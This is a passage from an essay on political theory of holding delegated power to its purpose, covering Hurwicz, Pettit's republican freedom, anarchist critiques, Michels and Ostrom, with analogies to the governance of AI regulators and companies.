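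On the eve of the revolution, the government owed about £1 million, or between 2 and 3 percent of national output. By 1697 it owed £16.7 million, about 40 percent of output, and by 1720 it owed £54 million. Meanwhile, the interest rate it paid on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 8 percent in 1698, 5 percent in 1721 and 3 percent in 1731. North and Weingast reason that lenders must have come to see the government as a safer borrower, since it borrowed far more and still paid a lower rate.

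Critics have disputed both the timing and the cause. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), the economic historian Gregory Clark studied what private investors earned on land and other capital over about three centuries, and found no change he could trace to the revolution of 1688. He concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600. If so, the revolution can't explain why people felt safe investing in farms and businesses, though it might still explain why they lent to the government.

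Sussman and Yafeh examine British government debt in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper that reuses North and Weingast's title. They find that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders demand in case a borrower doesn't pay, stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution. For much of the eighteenth century, interest rates rose and fell with wars and political instability. North and Weingast's own figures partly support this finding, since the government was still paying 14 percent five years after the revolution. The fall to 3 percent took almost 40 more years, including a long period of relative peace after 1713, so the new constitution can't fully explain the fall.

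Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, notes the further objection that the most important reforms came gradually and before 1688. He defends the revolution's importance but credits different constitutional reforms from those North and Weingast singled out.

The amount the Crown borrowed is better evidence for North and Weingast's argument than the interest rate. They report that on the eve of the 1688 revolution, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6 to 30 percent. Within nine years, lenders supplied about 16 times as much. A government at war will accept expensive loans, but desperation alone doesn't explain the increase, because the kings before 1688 were often desperate too. Lenders probably thought that repayment had become more likely, while still charging for the risk that the government would lose a war or fall. Higher taxes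 must also have helped, because they gave the government more money to repay with.

*The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026) draws on this history to argue that American presidents can lose power by refusing to accept limits. The argument is by analogy, but one of its examples shows how hard it can be for an agency to bind itself. Companies applying for US semiconductor grants under the CHIPS programme were uneasy about terms that left decisions to "the discretion of the government". They wanted courts to hold the government to the reasonableness standard usual in commercial contracts. The grant office's lawyers concluded that it had no authority to agree, because a general statute had already set the standard for reviewing its decisions. An AI regulator that wanted to promise companies it would never fine them for incidents they reported could have the same difficulty, and companies would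 have little reason to rely on its promise unless the legislature wrote it into law.

### Who guards the guardians

Captains, lenders and voters can restrain a ruler, but they too can take bribes or neglect the job. The economist Leonid Hurwicz addresses this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He distinguishes the game that a law describes from the "true game" that people play, which includes illegal moves. Economists sometimes say that an equilibrium enforces itself because no player can gain by changing his own move, but Hurwicz objects that this compares only the legal moves. In the true game, the agency in the delegation model could ignore its ceiling and see whether anyone stops it.

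A rule therefore needs guardians, who need guardians of their own, and so on. Hurwicz notes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", but he thinks the series can stop for several reasons. Some people are honest and have the power to discipline others, and a well-run society tries to make them judges. Voters can be the final guardians, since they can vote out elected officials who let their subordinates misbehave.

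Officials can also enforce rules out of ambition rather than honesty. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt members, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz also suggests arranging guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so there is no need for a fourth guard. He says the circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard behave honestly, but this assumes most of what he needs to show. Suppose guard 1 steals the treasure and offers guard 2 a share to keep quiet. If guard 2 accepts, guard 3 should report him, but guard 3 can take a share too, because only guard 1, the thief, is watching him.

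The circle removes the infinite series but leaves the guards with the same problem as the merchants and farmers. A guard who expects the others to be honest has reason to be honest too, since they will report him if he isn't, but a guard who expects them to be corrupt gains nothing by staying honest. It helps if every guard can see what all the others are doing, as in Myerson's court, because guard 1 then has to buy off two people who could each expose him directly. It also helps if one of the guards would earn more by exposing a theft than by sharing in it, as the officials behind the sting operation did.

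Oversight of AI could easily form a circle. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a company's models, a regulator supervises the evaluator, and the company can take the regulator to court. This arrangement has the same weakness as any system that relies on complaints. If the evaluator and the regulator let a dangerous model through, the only member left to object is the company that wants to sell it.

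## The republican standard: power controlled by those subject to it

In the circle of evaluator, regulator and company, each member answers to another member, and none answers to the people a dangerous model could hurt. Republican philosophers would object to this even if all three behaved well. They hold that people are free only if they share in controlling any power that can interfere with their lives. (The name refers to the Roman republic and has nothing to do with the American party.)

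### The kindly master

The standard republican example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never gives an order, so the slave spends each day as he likes. Republicans argue that he is still unfree, though he would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you. He does as he likes only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. The slave therefore has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods.

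Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, built an influential modern theory on this idea. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares it with two other views. Hobbes thought that people are free in a choice if nothing prevents them from doing what they want. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin avoided this result by requiring every door to be open, including doors the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes.

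*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misleading the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. One party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices more or less at will. Domination is a serious wrong when it extends to basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. Since no protection is complete, Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", by which people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

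Interference isn't always domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Like Ulysses's crew, the friend interferes on terms set by the person he restrains. If the friend kept the key because he had decided that drinking was bad for the drinker, he would dominate him. On this account, a powerful person's kindness and moral principles never make up for a lack of outside control over that person's power.

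In the delegation model, an agency that shares the legislature's aims needs no ceiling on its discretion, because only the agency's decisions matter in the model. But if a regulator could switch off any AI model without giving reasons, a newspaper that relied on one would still hesitate to criticise the regulator, even if the regulator always chose well. Republicans count this dependence as a loss of freedom, even if the regulator would never have retaliated.

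Simpson reports that some critics think the only thing that matters here is a low probability of interference over time. Pettit agrees that probability matters, but thinks that living under someone's power is a separate ground for complaint. When applied to a regulator, the two views have much the same implications. Nobody can predict how its leaders will behave in twenty years, so even someone who cares only about probability should want outside controls.

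### Private power and state power

Republicans call domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. An employer who could fire someone for speaking out holds the private kind of power, as does a husband whom the law gives control over his wife. The state can reduce such power through employment, family and criminal law, and by supporting people who have no income, since desperate people will sign contracts that leave them at someone's mercy. But a state strong enough to do this could dominate people itself. An AI regulator that stops companies from abusing their users reduces dominium but may add to imperium.

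Pettit cares about the domination of organisations only for its effect on the people in them. So a company that complains of being dominated by a regulator would have to show what the regulator's power does to its staff or owners. Its users could complain on their own behalf.

Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate people, and offers a remedy for each. A state could hold people inside its borders, so a constitution should guarantee the right to leave. It could single out individuals, so its laws should be general, stable and intelligible, and officials should apply them uniformly. He thinks this probably requires dividing power among bodies that check each other, including independent courts. A state could also impose whatever general laws it pleased, so citizens need elections and contestation, the ability to challenge a decision before a body that can change it. He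 also counts challenges in the media and on the streets as contestation.

Each citizen should have an equal share in this control. Some decisions will still go against people, but they should be able to put this down to bad luck, a requirement Pettit calls the tough-luck test. If the government decides to build a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think that the system would have chosen the site even if no official had anything against you.

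Suppose the EU's AI Office ordered an American developer to withdraw a model. The order would pass the test if the office's proper procedure would have led to the same order against a European developer with the same model. A court could check this against other cases, but it might find none similar enough because so few companies build frontier models. Users outside the EU would be even worse off, because they have no vote there.

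### Simpson's case that republican freedom is impossible

Elections and courts control a government only if it obeys them. Pettit's remedies therefore depend in the end on the people's readiness to resist, through protest, civil disobedience and, at the limit, revolution. Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this defeats the theory, because a people strong enough to control the state is strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reconstruct his argument in ten steps, which come down to these:

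1. People are free only if there is outside control over every person, organisation or team that could interfere with them.
2. The state is an organisation with great power to interfere.
3. Only the people can control the state.
4. They can do so as a potential team, meaning that they could act together against it although they aren't doing so now.
5. If the people have this power, then potential teams in general already have the powers they would have if they acted together.
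6. Many potential teams, including the people as a whole, could overpower any individual, whatever the law says.
7. Such a power is domination, so everybody lives under domination.
8. Only self-restraint holds these teams back, and self-restraint isn't outside control, so nobody can be free.

Most of the dispute is about premise 5. To support it, Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower the slave, but none could alone. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of each of the two. Simpson argues that the slave is under their power even if all three are kind, since it still makes sense for him to ingratiate himself with them.

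He gives a more realistic case in which a Dalit (a member of a group once called "Untouchable") draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he can fend off one attacker, but if an angry villager looks for an accomplice, he is at the mercy of the bystanders. If all the villagers come to reject caste, he can draw water without fear. But only their convictions have changed, and Pettit doesn't count convictions as control.

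Pettit could reply that the kind masters have no power over the slave, since none of them could harm him unless another master changed his mind. Simpson answers that no single citizen could bring down a government either. If the masters have no joint power over the slave, then the people have no joint power over the state, so the state dominates everyone.

Simpson would give up premise 1. He concludes that older republicans were right that freedom has to depend partly on civic virtue, including people's willingness not to gang up on each other.

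### Which premise fails

Lovett and Pettit deny premise 5. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Many people live nearby, and any two of them could overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't attack her together unless each knew that the other wanted to and they had an obvious time and place to do it. Sounding out a neighbour would be risky, because most people would be appalled. The jogger therefore has no reason to fear every pair of people who live by the park.

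Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team once its members have the necessary knowledge of each other and a way to act on it, even if the group has no wish to act. Their example is white customers in an early twentieth-century café in the American South. If each knew that the others would back him in throwing out a Black customer, they dominated that customer even while they let him drink his coffee.

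Citizens of a healthy democracy can act together effectively against an abusive government, because they expect others to support a protest and have civic groups to organise it. Lovett and Pettit deny that this ability would let citizens turn on an individual, because the norms that lead people to protest against an abuse of power would also lead them to oppose anyone who tried to start a persecution.

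This reply defeats Simpson's claim that domination is inescapable. Whether people can act together depends on what they know about each other, so they may be able to resist the government without being able to attack the jogger. But the reply offers less protection than it seems to. The three kind masters could probably agree to act together in minutes. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might then have reason to fear them, but they say he fears that the masters will *become* able to dominate him. That distinction is little help to someone who wanted freedom to stop flattering people. The reply also relies on most citizens refusing to join a persecution, which is close to the civic virtue that Simpson said republicans would need.

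Pettit later distinguished groups that make plans from groups that only carry out ready-made ones. A local council can decide what to do about any new danger, while the lifeguards it hires have set responses to a few emergencies. Pettit thinks the people are more like the lifeguards. The people have procedures for voting, protesting and going to court, but none for persecuting anyone. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to jointly attack cyclists.

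Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, objects that the people could harm someone just by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit replies that this would take a plan too, since people would have to expect each other to stop. That is doubtful, because doing nothing takes little coordination. In the earlier example, the farmers don't plan to ruin the merchants, but they stay out and the ruler takes his 3. Pettit could say that the ruler dominates the merchants and the farmers don't, but the merchants would lose just as much.

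### Is the real wrong inferiority?

Pettit also draws a larger objection from Kolodny's 2023 book. Kolodny thinks people object to slavery and caste chiefly because they involve subordination, or ranking below another person. You can rank below others because you are under someone's power, have less influence than others, or get less respect for no good reason. Only human beings can rank above or below each other, so nobody can be inferior to a state or a company, but citizens can object to ranking below officials, who are human beings. In Kolodny's view, this complaint loses its force if officials use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own rules, answer to citizens and give everyone an equal opportunity to influence them.

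Pettit replies that slaves surely complain first about what the master can do to them, and only then about their rank. He also argues that if rank were the whole problem, a powerful person could solve it by changing his attitude. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora would have no problem if Torvald were a kindly master, full of goodwill and perhaps regretful of his power, even if the law stayed the same. Pettit also finds it unclear whether anyone has to force officials to meet Kolodny's conditions, so they might likewise meet them by choice.

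Pettit's argument is stronger when the worry is that an authority will abandon its purpose, because attitudes can change with every new officeholder. But Kolodny has identified a wrong that outside control may not correct. A benefits office could follow every rule, give everyone a right of appeal, and still treat poor applicants as lesser people.

The two views also lead to different complaints about AI. For Kolodny, a complaint about an AI company's power has to be about the people who run it, whereas Pettit thinks the company itself can dominate people. An AI system might be able to as well, since Pettit defines an agent as anything that can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representation of them. But he isn't writing about AI, and he adds that an agent can't dominate anyone unless it is aware of its power to interfere.

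### Officials who protect people and dominate them

A state that protects people from private domination needs officials to inspect workplaces, pay benefits and enforce the law. In *Taming the Machine*, Yang (2024) argues that republicans have underestimated the danger from these officials. Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because she thought no particular person was responsible for it. Yang keeps Pettit's assumption that only agents can dominate, but looks at the power that the whole system gives them. Yang argues that republicans rely mainly on legislation to control officials, and that legislation doesn't effectively constrain how officials use their power. Yang adds that insulating agencies further undermines non-domination, and that the republican approach also leaves citizens too little part in government.

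In the delegation model, even the best ceiling lets the agency choose exactly the test length it wants in 60 percent of cases. Contestation can reduce this freedom. If a company or a member of the public can make the agency justify its choice to a tribunal, the agency no longer decides at will. But the tribunal then needs a way to judge how long the test should have been, which only the agency knows. Yang also proposes a broader idea of the virtues that officials need, so this theory too depends partly on character.

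### Scoring the oversight of AI

An AI company that follows its own safety policy but could rewrite it tomorrow resembles the kindly master. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, acknowledges that frontier developers have put more into safety than any law required. But Rost says they still dominate people in exactly Pettit's sense, because they have uncontrolled power to interfere in the lives of those their releases affect, who can't contest their decisions.

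Rost's claim needs more argument. A company clearly has such power over a business that it could cut off from a model the business depends on, or over users it could mislead through the model's answers. Releasing a model that a criminal might use against a hospital exposes people to danger, which may be worse, but it looks more like recklessness than domination. Pettit does include some cases where one party can act with negligent indifference to others, so the claim is defensible.

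Rost rates six arrangements. Four govern AI through public bodies: American courts' use of sentencing software, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices, the EU's AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The fifth is frontier developers' voluntary commitments. The sixth is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and which people often propose as a model for AI.

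The method is to ask the same six questions about each arrangement:

- **Legitimacy:** does it justify its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept?
- **Accountability:** does an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences?
- **Corrigibility:** can outsiders correct or halt the AI system?
- **Non-domination:** can affected people effectively contest decisions?
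- **Subsidiarity:** does authority sit at the right level, from local to international?
- **Resilience:** would the arrangement hold up under stress?

Rost answers each question with one of four ratings, using written indicators for each rating and citing evidence from laws, official documents and research.

| Question | Sentencing software | FDA | EU AI Act | IAEA | UK institute | Company commitments |
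|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
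| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA comes closest to meeting the standard of non-domination, because doctors needn't follow a device's recommendation and patients can seek another diagnosis. Defendants can't inspect COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates their risk of reoffending. The EU's law gives people a right to an explanation, but it is unclear how far they can enforce it, and civil society groups lack the data to audit high-risk systems. The companies fail this standard because they revise their commitments without consulting the people affected.

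Rost suggests that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most consistently, and that arrangements come under more strain as AI systems become more capable relative to their overseers. Rost proposes that this is because people have to understand a decision before they can contest it, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. In an earlier paper, Rost applied the six dimensions to superintelligent AI and found structural failures on four.

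These ratings depend heavily on the judgement of one person, Rost, who devised the framework, chose the cases and gave all 36 ratings. Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. The paper's appendix lists three ratings that a second analyst could reasonably change, including the EU's "adequate" for subsidiarity and for resilience. If both fell to "strained", the EU would have five weak ratings instead of three, while the UK institute has four. The pattern of increasing strain would then break, because the institute deals with more capable AI than most systems the EU law covers.

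Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases, compared with three each for accountability, corrigibility and resilience. This difference is just as fragile, because changing the EU's resilience rating alone would tie resilience with legitimacy. The result for non-domination, which is weak in five cases, is more robust.

Rost rates the UK institute "failing" on corrigibility because it can't force a company to change or withhold a model. The companies are rated only "strained", although Rost says that no institution can force them to do so either. Rost gives them credit for correcting themselves, but concedes that a reviewer could reasonably prefer "failing". On Pettit's view, the companies deserve no such credit, because a master who treats people kindly still has unchecked power over them. Rost's claim that no institution can force the companies to act is also out of date in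 the EU, where the AI Office has been able to demand corrective steps since August 2026.

The non-domination ratings don't always concern the same kind of victim. For sentencing software, the victims are defendants. For the UK institute, Rost stresses that companies can withdraw their cooperation and leave the institute with no recourse, but a government body isn't the sort of victim Pettit has in mind. Rost also treats COMPAS's higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants as domination, but this is a different serious wrong. Defendants who couldn't challenge the program would still be under its users' power even if it made equally few errors for everyone.

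The table couldn't show that more capable AI causes worse oversight, even if other raters agreed with every cell. The companies have the most capable models and the weakest rules, but Rost notes that ordering the arrangements by the maturity of their institutions would fit the ratings about as well. The FDA, which has legal powers and has regulated since 1906, has only one weak rating.

The companies' "failing" rating for non-domination is one of the easier ones to check, because someone can look for a body that hears complaints about a planned release and can stop it. Still, Rost leaves out the right to sue for harm, which Pettit counts as protection against private domination. A lawsuit may make a company more careful next time, but it usually comes after the model is released and the harm has happened.

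## The anarchist argument that delegated power serves itself

Republicans would let a state protect people from private power, provided that courts, elections and a public ready to resist can control the state. Anarchists think this control fails. Most of them accept rules and organisation, but they reject rulers who can impose rules on everyone else. Their case contains three separate claims:

- No state has a right to be obeyed.
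- People who hold delegated power acquire interests of their own and come to serve those.
- The state is itself a structure of domination, so it can't be the cure for domination.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The claim about interests bears most directly on whether an authority will keep to its purpose, and it applies to a trade union or an AI safety institute as much as to a state.

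### Whether anyone has a duty to obey

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, distinguishes power from authority. A thief with a gun has the power to take your wallet, but he has no right to it. Authority is a right to be obeyed, and to obey is to do what someone says because he says it. Suppose a ship is sinking and everyone is following the captain's orders about the lifeboats. Wolff would follow them too, because disobeying would cause harmful confusion. But he would also follow a passenger's orders if everyone else were following them, so he isn't acknowledging that the captain has a right to be obeyed.

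Wolff argues that anyone who can reason has a duty to decide for himself what is right. Obedience means leaving that decision to someone else, so no one can be morally bound to obey a state. People can still have reason to follow the law. An American on holiday in Britain follows British law because order is useful, and Wolff's anarchist follows American law for the same kind of reason.

The argument has a weak point, which Wolff partly admits. He thinks it is reasonable to accept a doctor's treatment without working out the medicine yourself, and he wonders whether it is ever reasonable to refuse to defer to experts in a world with so much technical expertise. If deferring to experts is reasonable, the duty to decide for yourself has large exceptions, and a competent AI regulator might fall under one. The regulator would then deserve trust only on its own subject, and only while its record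 was good.

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, starts from everyday moral judgements. The university's *The ‘moral illusion’ of governmental authority* (2011) describes a story he tells his students. A man in a crime-ridden neighbourhood locks criminals in his basement, then bills his neighbours for the service and threatens to lock up anyone who won't pay. Most people find this outrageous, although the man is doing what a simple government does.

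In Cato Unbound's *The Problem of Authority*, Huemer looks for a reason to judge a government differently from private people. He never signed a social contract. Living in a country can't count as agreeing to one unless the state already has a right to make people leave, which is what the argument has to prove. Majority support doesn't justify different treatment either, because if five of your friends vote to rob you and three vote against, the five still have no right to rob you. Huemer concludes that we should judge governments and private people by the same standards.

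Private people may sometimes use force, though. Suppose a lifeboat will sink unless the passengers bail water, and they refuse. Huemer thinks you may force them to bail at gunpoint, but not to pray to Poseidon or give $50 to your friend Sally. You may use only the force that a well-founded plan for saving the boat requires.

Hobbes's sovereign, by contrast, may judge for himself what the emergency requires. On Huemer's view, if the EU's AI Office used its safety requests to help European companies, it would be like the armed man in the lifeboat who makes the other passengers give $50 to Sally. Both use power for something other than the purpose that justified it. Limiting power to that purpose is a good standard for any overseer, and people who aren't anarchists can accept it too, but it won't stop an overseer who has the power to ignore it.

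Huemer and Wolff both deny that a command creates a duty regardless of its content. Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013) gives the example of an order not to slap strangers' crying children on an aeroplane. You should comply, but slapping them would be wrong even without the order. Some laws do seem to add a reason, such as a law telling everyone to drive on the left. Wolff could reply that the other drivers give you the reason, as the other passengers do on the sinking ship.

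Huemer would replace the state with protection agencies that compete for customers, and with private arbitrators to settle disputes. He expects the agencies to avoid fighting because it is expensive. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that one agency would come to dominate each area and turn into a minimal state. If Nozick was right, customers would again need a way to hold a powerful body to the purpose they hired it for.

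### Why delegates might stop representing people

In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin argued against socialists who wanted the workers to take over the state. He predicted that workers who governed would "cease to be workers", look down on ordinary workers and represent only themselves. He expected their rule to be a dictatorship, and he didn't believe the socialists' assurances that it would be short.

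Karl Marx copied out long passages of the book and wrote replies between them, which were later published as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* (1926). He wrote that a worker who governs is still a worker, just as a factory owner who joins a town council is still a capitalist. He asked whether all the members of a trade union sit on its executive committee. He thought that once economic classes had gone, sharing out public jobs would be a business matter that gave nobody power over anyone else, and he pointed Bakunin to the manager's job in a cooperative factory.

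The comparison with the factory owner helps Bakunin. The owner keeps his factory while he sits on the council, so his interests stay the same. A worker who becomes a full-time official gives up his old job and lives off the new one. Marx was right that some people have to act for others, but he assumed that a conflict of interest between them could come only from class. In the delegation model's terms, he thought the revolution would reduce the agent's bias to zero and make a ceiling unnecessary. Bakunin argues in *Marxism, Freedom and the State* that power corrupts those who wield it, which means that the office itself creates a bias.

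*Review of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* argues that Bolshevik rule in Russia proved Bakunin right, since party leaders took control of production much as he had said they would. He made this impressive prediction more than 40 years in advance. But the Bolsheviks also banned rival parties and independent newspapers, so their record can't show what happens to delegates who have to face opponents.

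The German sociologist Robert Michels studied a body whose members could vote its leaders out. He belonged to Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 and described it in *Political Parties* (1911). He starts, in the selections published as Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, from the point that democracy needs organisation, because workers can't press their claims without it. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

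1. Hundreds of thousands of members can't run a party from day to day, so they need full-time leaders.
2. The leaders become skilled at the work, know more than the members, and control the party's money and newspapers.
3. Members find it hard to judge them and harder to replace them.
4. The leaders' income and standing come to depend on the party, so they start protecting the party even at the expense of its aims.

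According to *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the party's small elite came to treat the organisation as an end in itself instead of a means to revolution. In theory, delegate conferences controlled the leaders. Michels called it an iron law that "Who says organization, says oligarchy," because he thought such controls would always fail.

Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that at least a tendency of this kind exists, and notes that party work gave some people a better social position and a fairly comfortable life. A worker who had become an editor would not want to go back to the factory. In August 1914, after years of speeches against war, the party's members of parliament voted to fund one. This looks like an example of Michels's law, but many ordinary members also supported the war, so the leaders may have been following them.

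### A union that voted its leaders out

The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, which organised printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956) because it seemed to break Michels's law. Two lasting parties competed for the union's offices, and sitting officers often lost. In most American unions of the time, a single group held power without organised opposition.

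The explanation fits Michels's reasoning quite well. Union officers didn't earn much more than skilled printers, and printers were proud of their trade, so an officer who lost an election could go back to printing without feeling ruined. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with each other, and they had clubs where they could talk politics and learn to organise without the officers' help. The local unions were also older than the national one and had kept much of their independence, so no national leader could easily control them all.

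A single exception refutes an iron law but not a tendency. Lipset and his colleagues thought that few organisations had the printers' advantages, and they were nearly as gloomy as Michels about the rest. Still, their study suggests that leaders give up power more easily when they have something good to return to, and that members can replace them more easily when the opposition has its own organisation. An official at an AI regulator usually has a good job to return to, but if it is at a company he inspects, he may be too lenient with that company.

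### Whether a state can cure domination

Kinna and Prichard (2019), in *Anarchism and non-domination*, use republicans' own standard to criticize them. They show that nineteenth-century anarchists used the same language of masters and slaves, but applied it to property and the state. The French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon pointed out that when masters freed their slaves, they kept the land. The freed people had nothing to live on, so they became tenants and paid the owners. Leo Tolstoy imagined a slave owner who could no longer order "slave John" to clean out his cesspool. The owner still had money, so he could choose from hundreds of poor Johns who would be glad of the job.

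Pettit would have the state help the Johns with an income and employment law. According to *Anarchism and non-domination*, this only shifts domination from the poor to the rich, because the state still has to enforce the right to exclusive control over property. Pettit has compared living under a state to living under gravity. He says wealth would pile up in fewer and fewer hands without one. Kinna and Prichard reply that wealth piles up because of how private property works, so Pettit might not need the state if the property rules were different.

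Kinna and Prichard are right that the present state and chaos aren't the only options. But private property isn't the only source of private domination. In Simpson's example of the village well, the upper-caste villagers can threaten the Dalit man because they outnumber him, even if they own nothing. Proudhon proposed that people should hold things only while they use them, on terms they negotiate with each other. Some negotiations will fail, and then somebody has to decide the matter and enforce the decision. Whoever does this will have power to interfere. Kinna and Prichard say they aren't setting out the alternative in detail, and they doubt that the problem has a full solution.

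Humphries (2021), in *Domination, the State and Anarchism*, argues that every state dominates because it must be able to shut people out on the arbitrary ground that they were born elsewhere. But he adds that some states dominate less than others, depending on their structure and on how much power citizens have. So an anarchist who accepts this argument still has reason to care whether a state has good courts and elections.

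### Delegates on a short lead

Anarchists do delegate, but they try to give delegates almost no discretion. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* describes a version worked out by the American social theorist Murray Bookchin. Citizens in each town would meet in an assembly, debate and decide by majority vote. The towns would form a federation to handle matters that crossed their borders, but the assemblies would keep final authority.

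Suppose, for example, that three towns share a river, and a company wants some of the water to cool a data centre. Each assembly sends one delegate with written instructions. Town A will let the company take 10 to 20 percent of the summer flow, town B, which wants the company's fees, 15 to 25 percent, and town C 5 to 12 percent. No figure suits all three, and the delegates have no power to compromise, so they go home and report. C's assembly agrees to 16 percent if it gets a larger share of the fees. The delegates meet again, agree on 16 percent, and take the agreement back for all three assemblies to approve.

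If C's delegate had accepted 18 percent, his assembly could have recalled him that evening and rejected the deal. Delegates serve six-month terms and can't serve two in a row, so nobody makes a career of it. The federation employs people to measure the river, but they can't change the limit.

The written instruction works like the ceiling in the delegation model, and a breach is just as easy to see. Recall also gives the town a remedy without a court case. But if the delegate learns at the meeting that the river is running dangerously low, he can't act on it until his assembly has met. And if delegates rotate, the engineer who measures the river will understand it best after a few years, and Michels would expect the engineer to end up in charge.

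The United States tried much of this before it adopted its present constitution, though with state legislatures in place of assemblies. Under the Articles of Confederation, which came into force in 1781, a state could recall its delegates to Congress at any time, and nobody could serve for more than three years in six. Congress couldn't tax. It could only ask the states for money, and they often didn't pay. When Congress proposed a duty on imports, the change needed every state's consent, and in 1782 Rhode Island refused. The arrangement prevented Congress from seizing power, but it also left Congress unable to pay its debts, which was part of the job the states had given it.

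An emergency can also change what an organisation's leaders are willing to do. Spain's anarchist union federation, the CNT, had always refused to take part in government. In November 1936, with Franco's army closing in on Madrid, four of its leading members became ministers.

Groups without formal leaders can have informal ones, who are harder to remove. The American feminist Jo Freeman described this in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), drawing on the women's groups she knew. Friends who talked between meetings often made the decisions before anyone else arrived, and nobody could vote them out because they held no office. Freeman's remedy was to give named people specific tasks, make them answer to the group and rotate the jobs. This is close to what Bookchin wanted, so her objection applies to groups that avoid structure altogether.

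People who don't attend assemblies are a harder problem. Cosmos Institute points out that those who attend public sessions on the design of technology are usually activists, academics and professionals, and that Bookchin had no mechanism to stop an articulate minority from taking over. Recalling a delegate who breaks the assembly's instructions won't help residents who were at work when the assembly wrote them.

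### Ostrom's farmers

Elinor Ostrom, an American political economist, studied communities that managed fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation without handing them to the state or dividing them into private property. Many economists had expected this to fail, because each user gains by taking too much. Ostrom found that it often did fail, but that some arrangements had lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed what the lasting ones had in common:

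- It is clear who may use the resource.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the rules are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets the community make its own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones.

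Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared water for nearly a thousand years. The farmers on each canal divide its water and watch each other. A court above them has heard disputes between communities every Thursday morning outside the cathedral for at least five centuries.

The Valencia farmers work under conditions that the merchants and farmers in the earlier example lacked. Someone who takes too much water harms a neighbour who can see him do it, so monitoring takes almost no effort. Everyone expects to be there next year, and everyone could be the next victim. This is good evidence that people can hold each other to rules without a strong central authority under these conditions. But it only partly supports anarchism, since Ostrom's list includes a government that leaves the community alone, and a hostile government could presumably have closed the court.

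### When one person can destroy a city

A farmer who steals water deprives his neighbours of part of a crop. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if one offender could do far more damage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current.

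He says the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning that states can't reliably prevent crimes that small groups plan in secret, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody. His hypothesis is that if invention continues, some set of technologies will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of its economic output that lasts over a decade.

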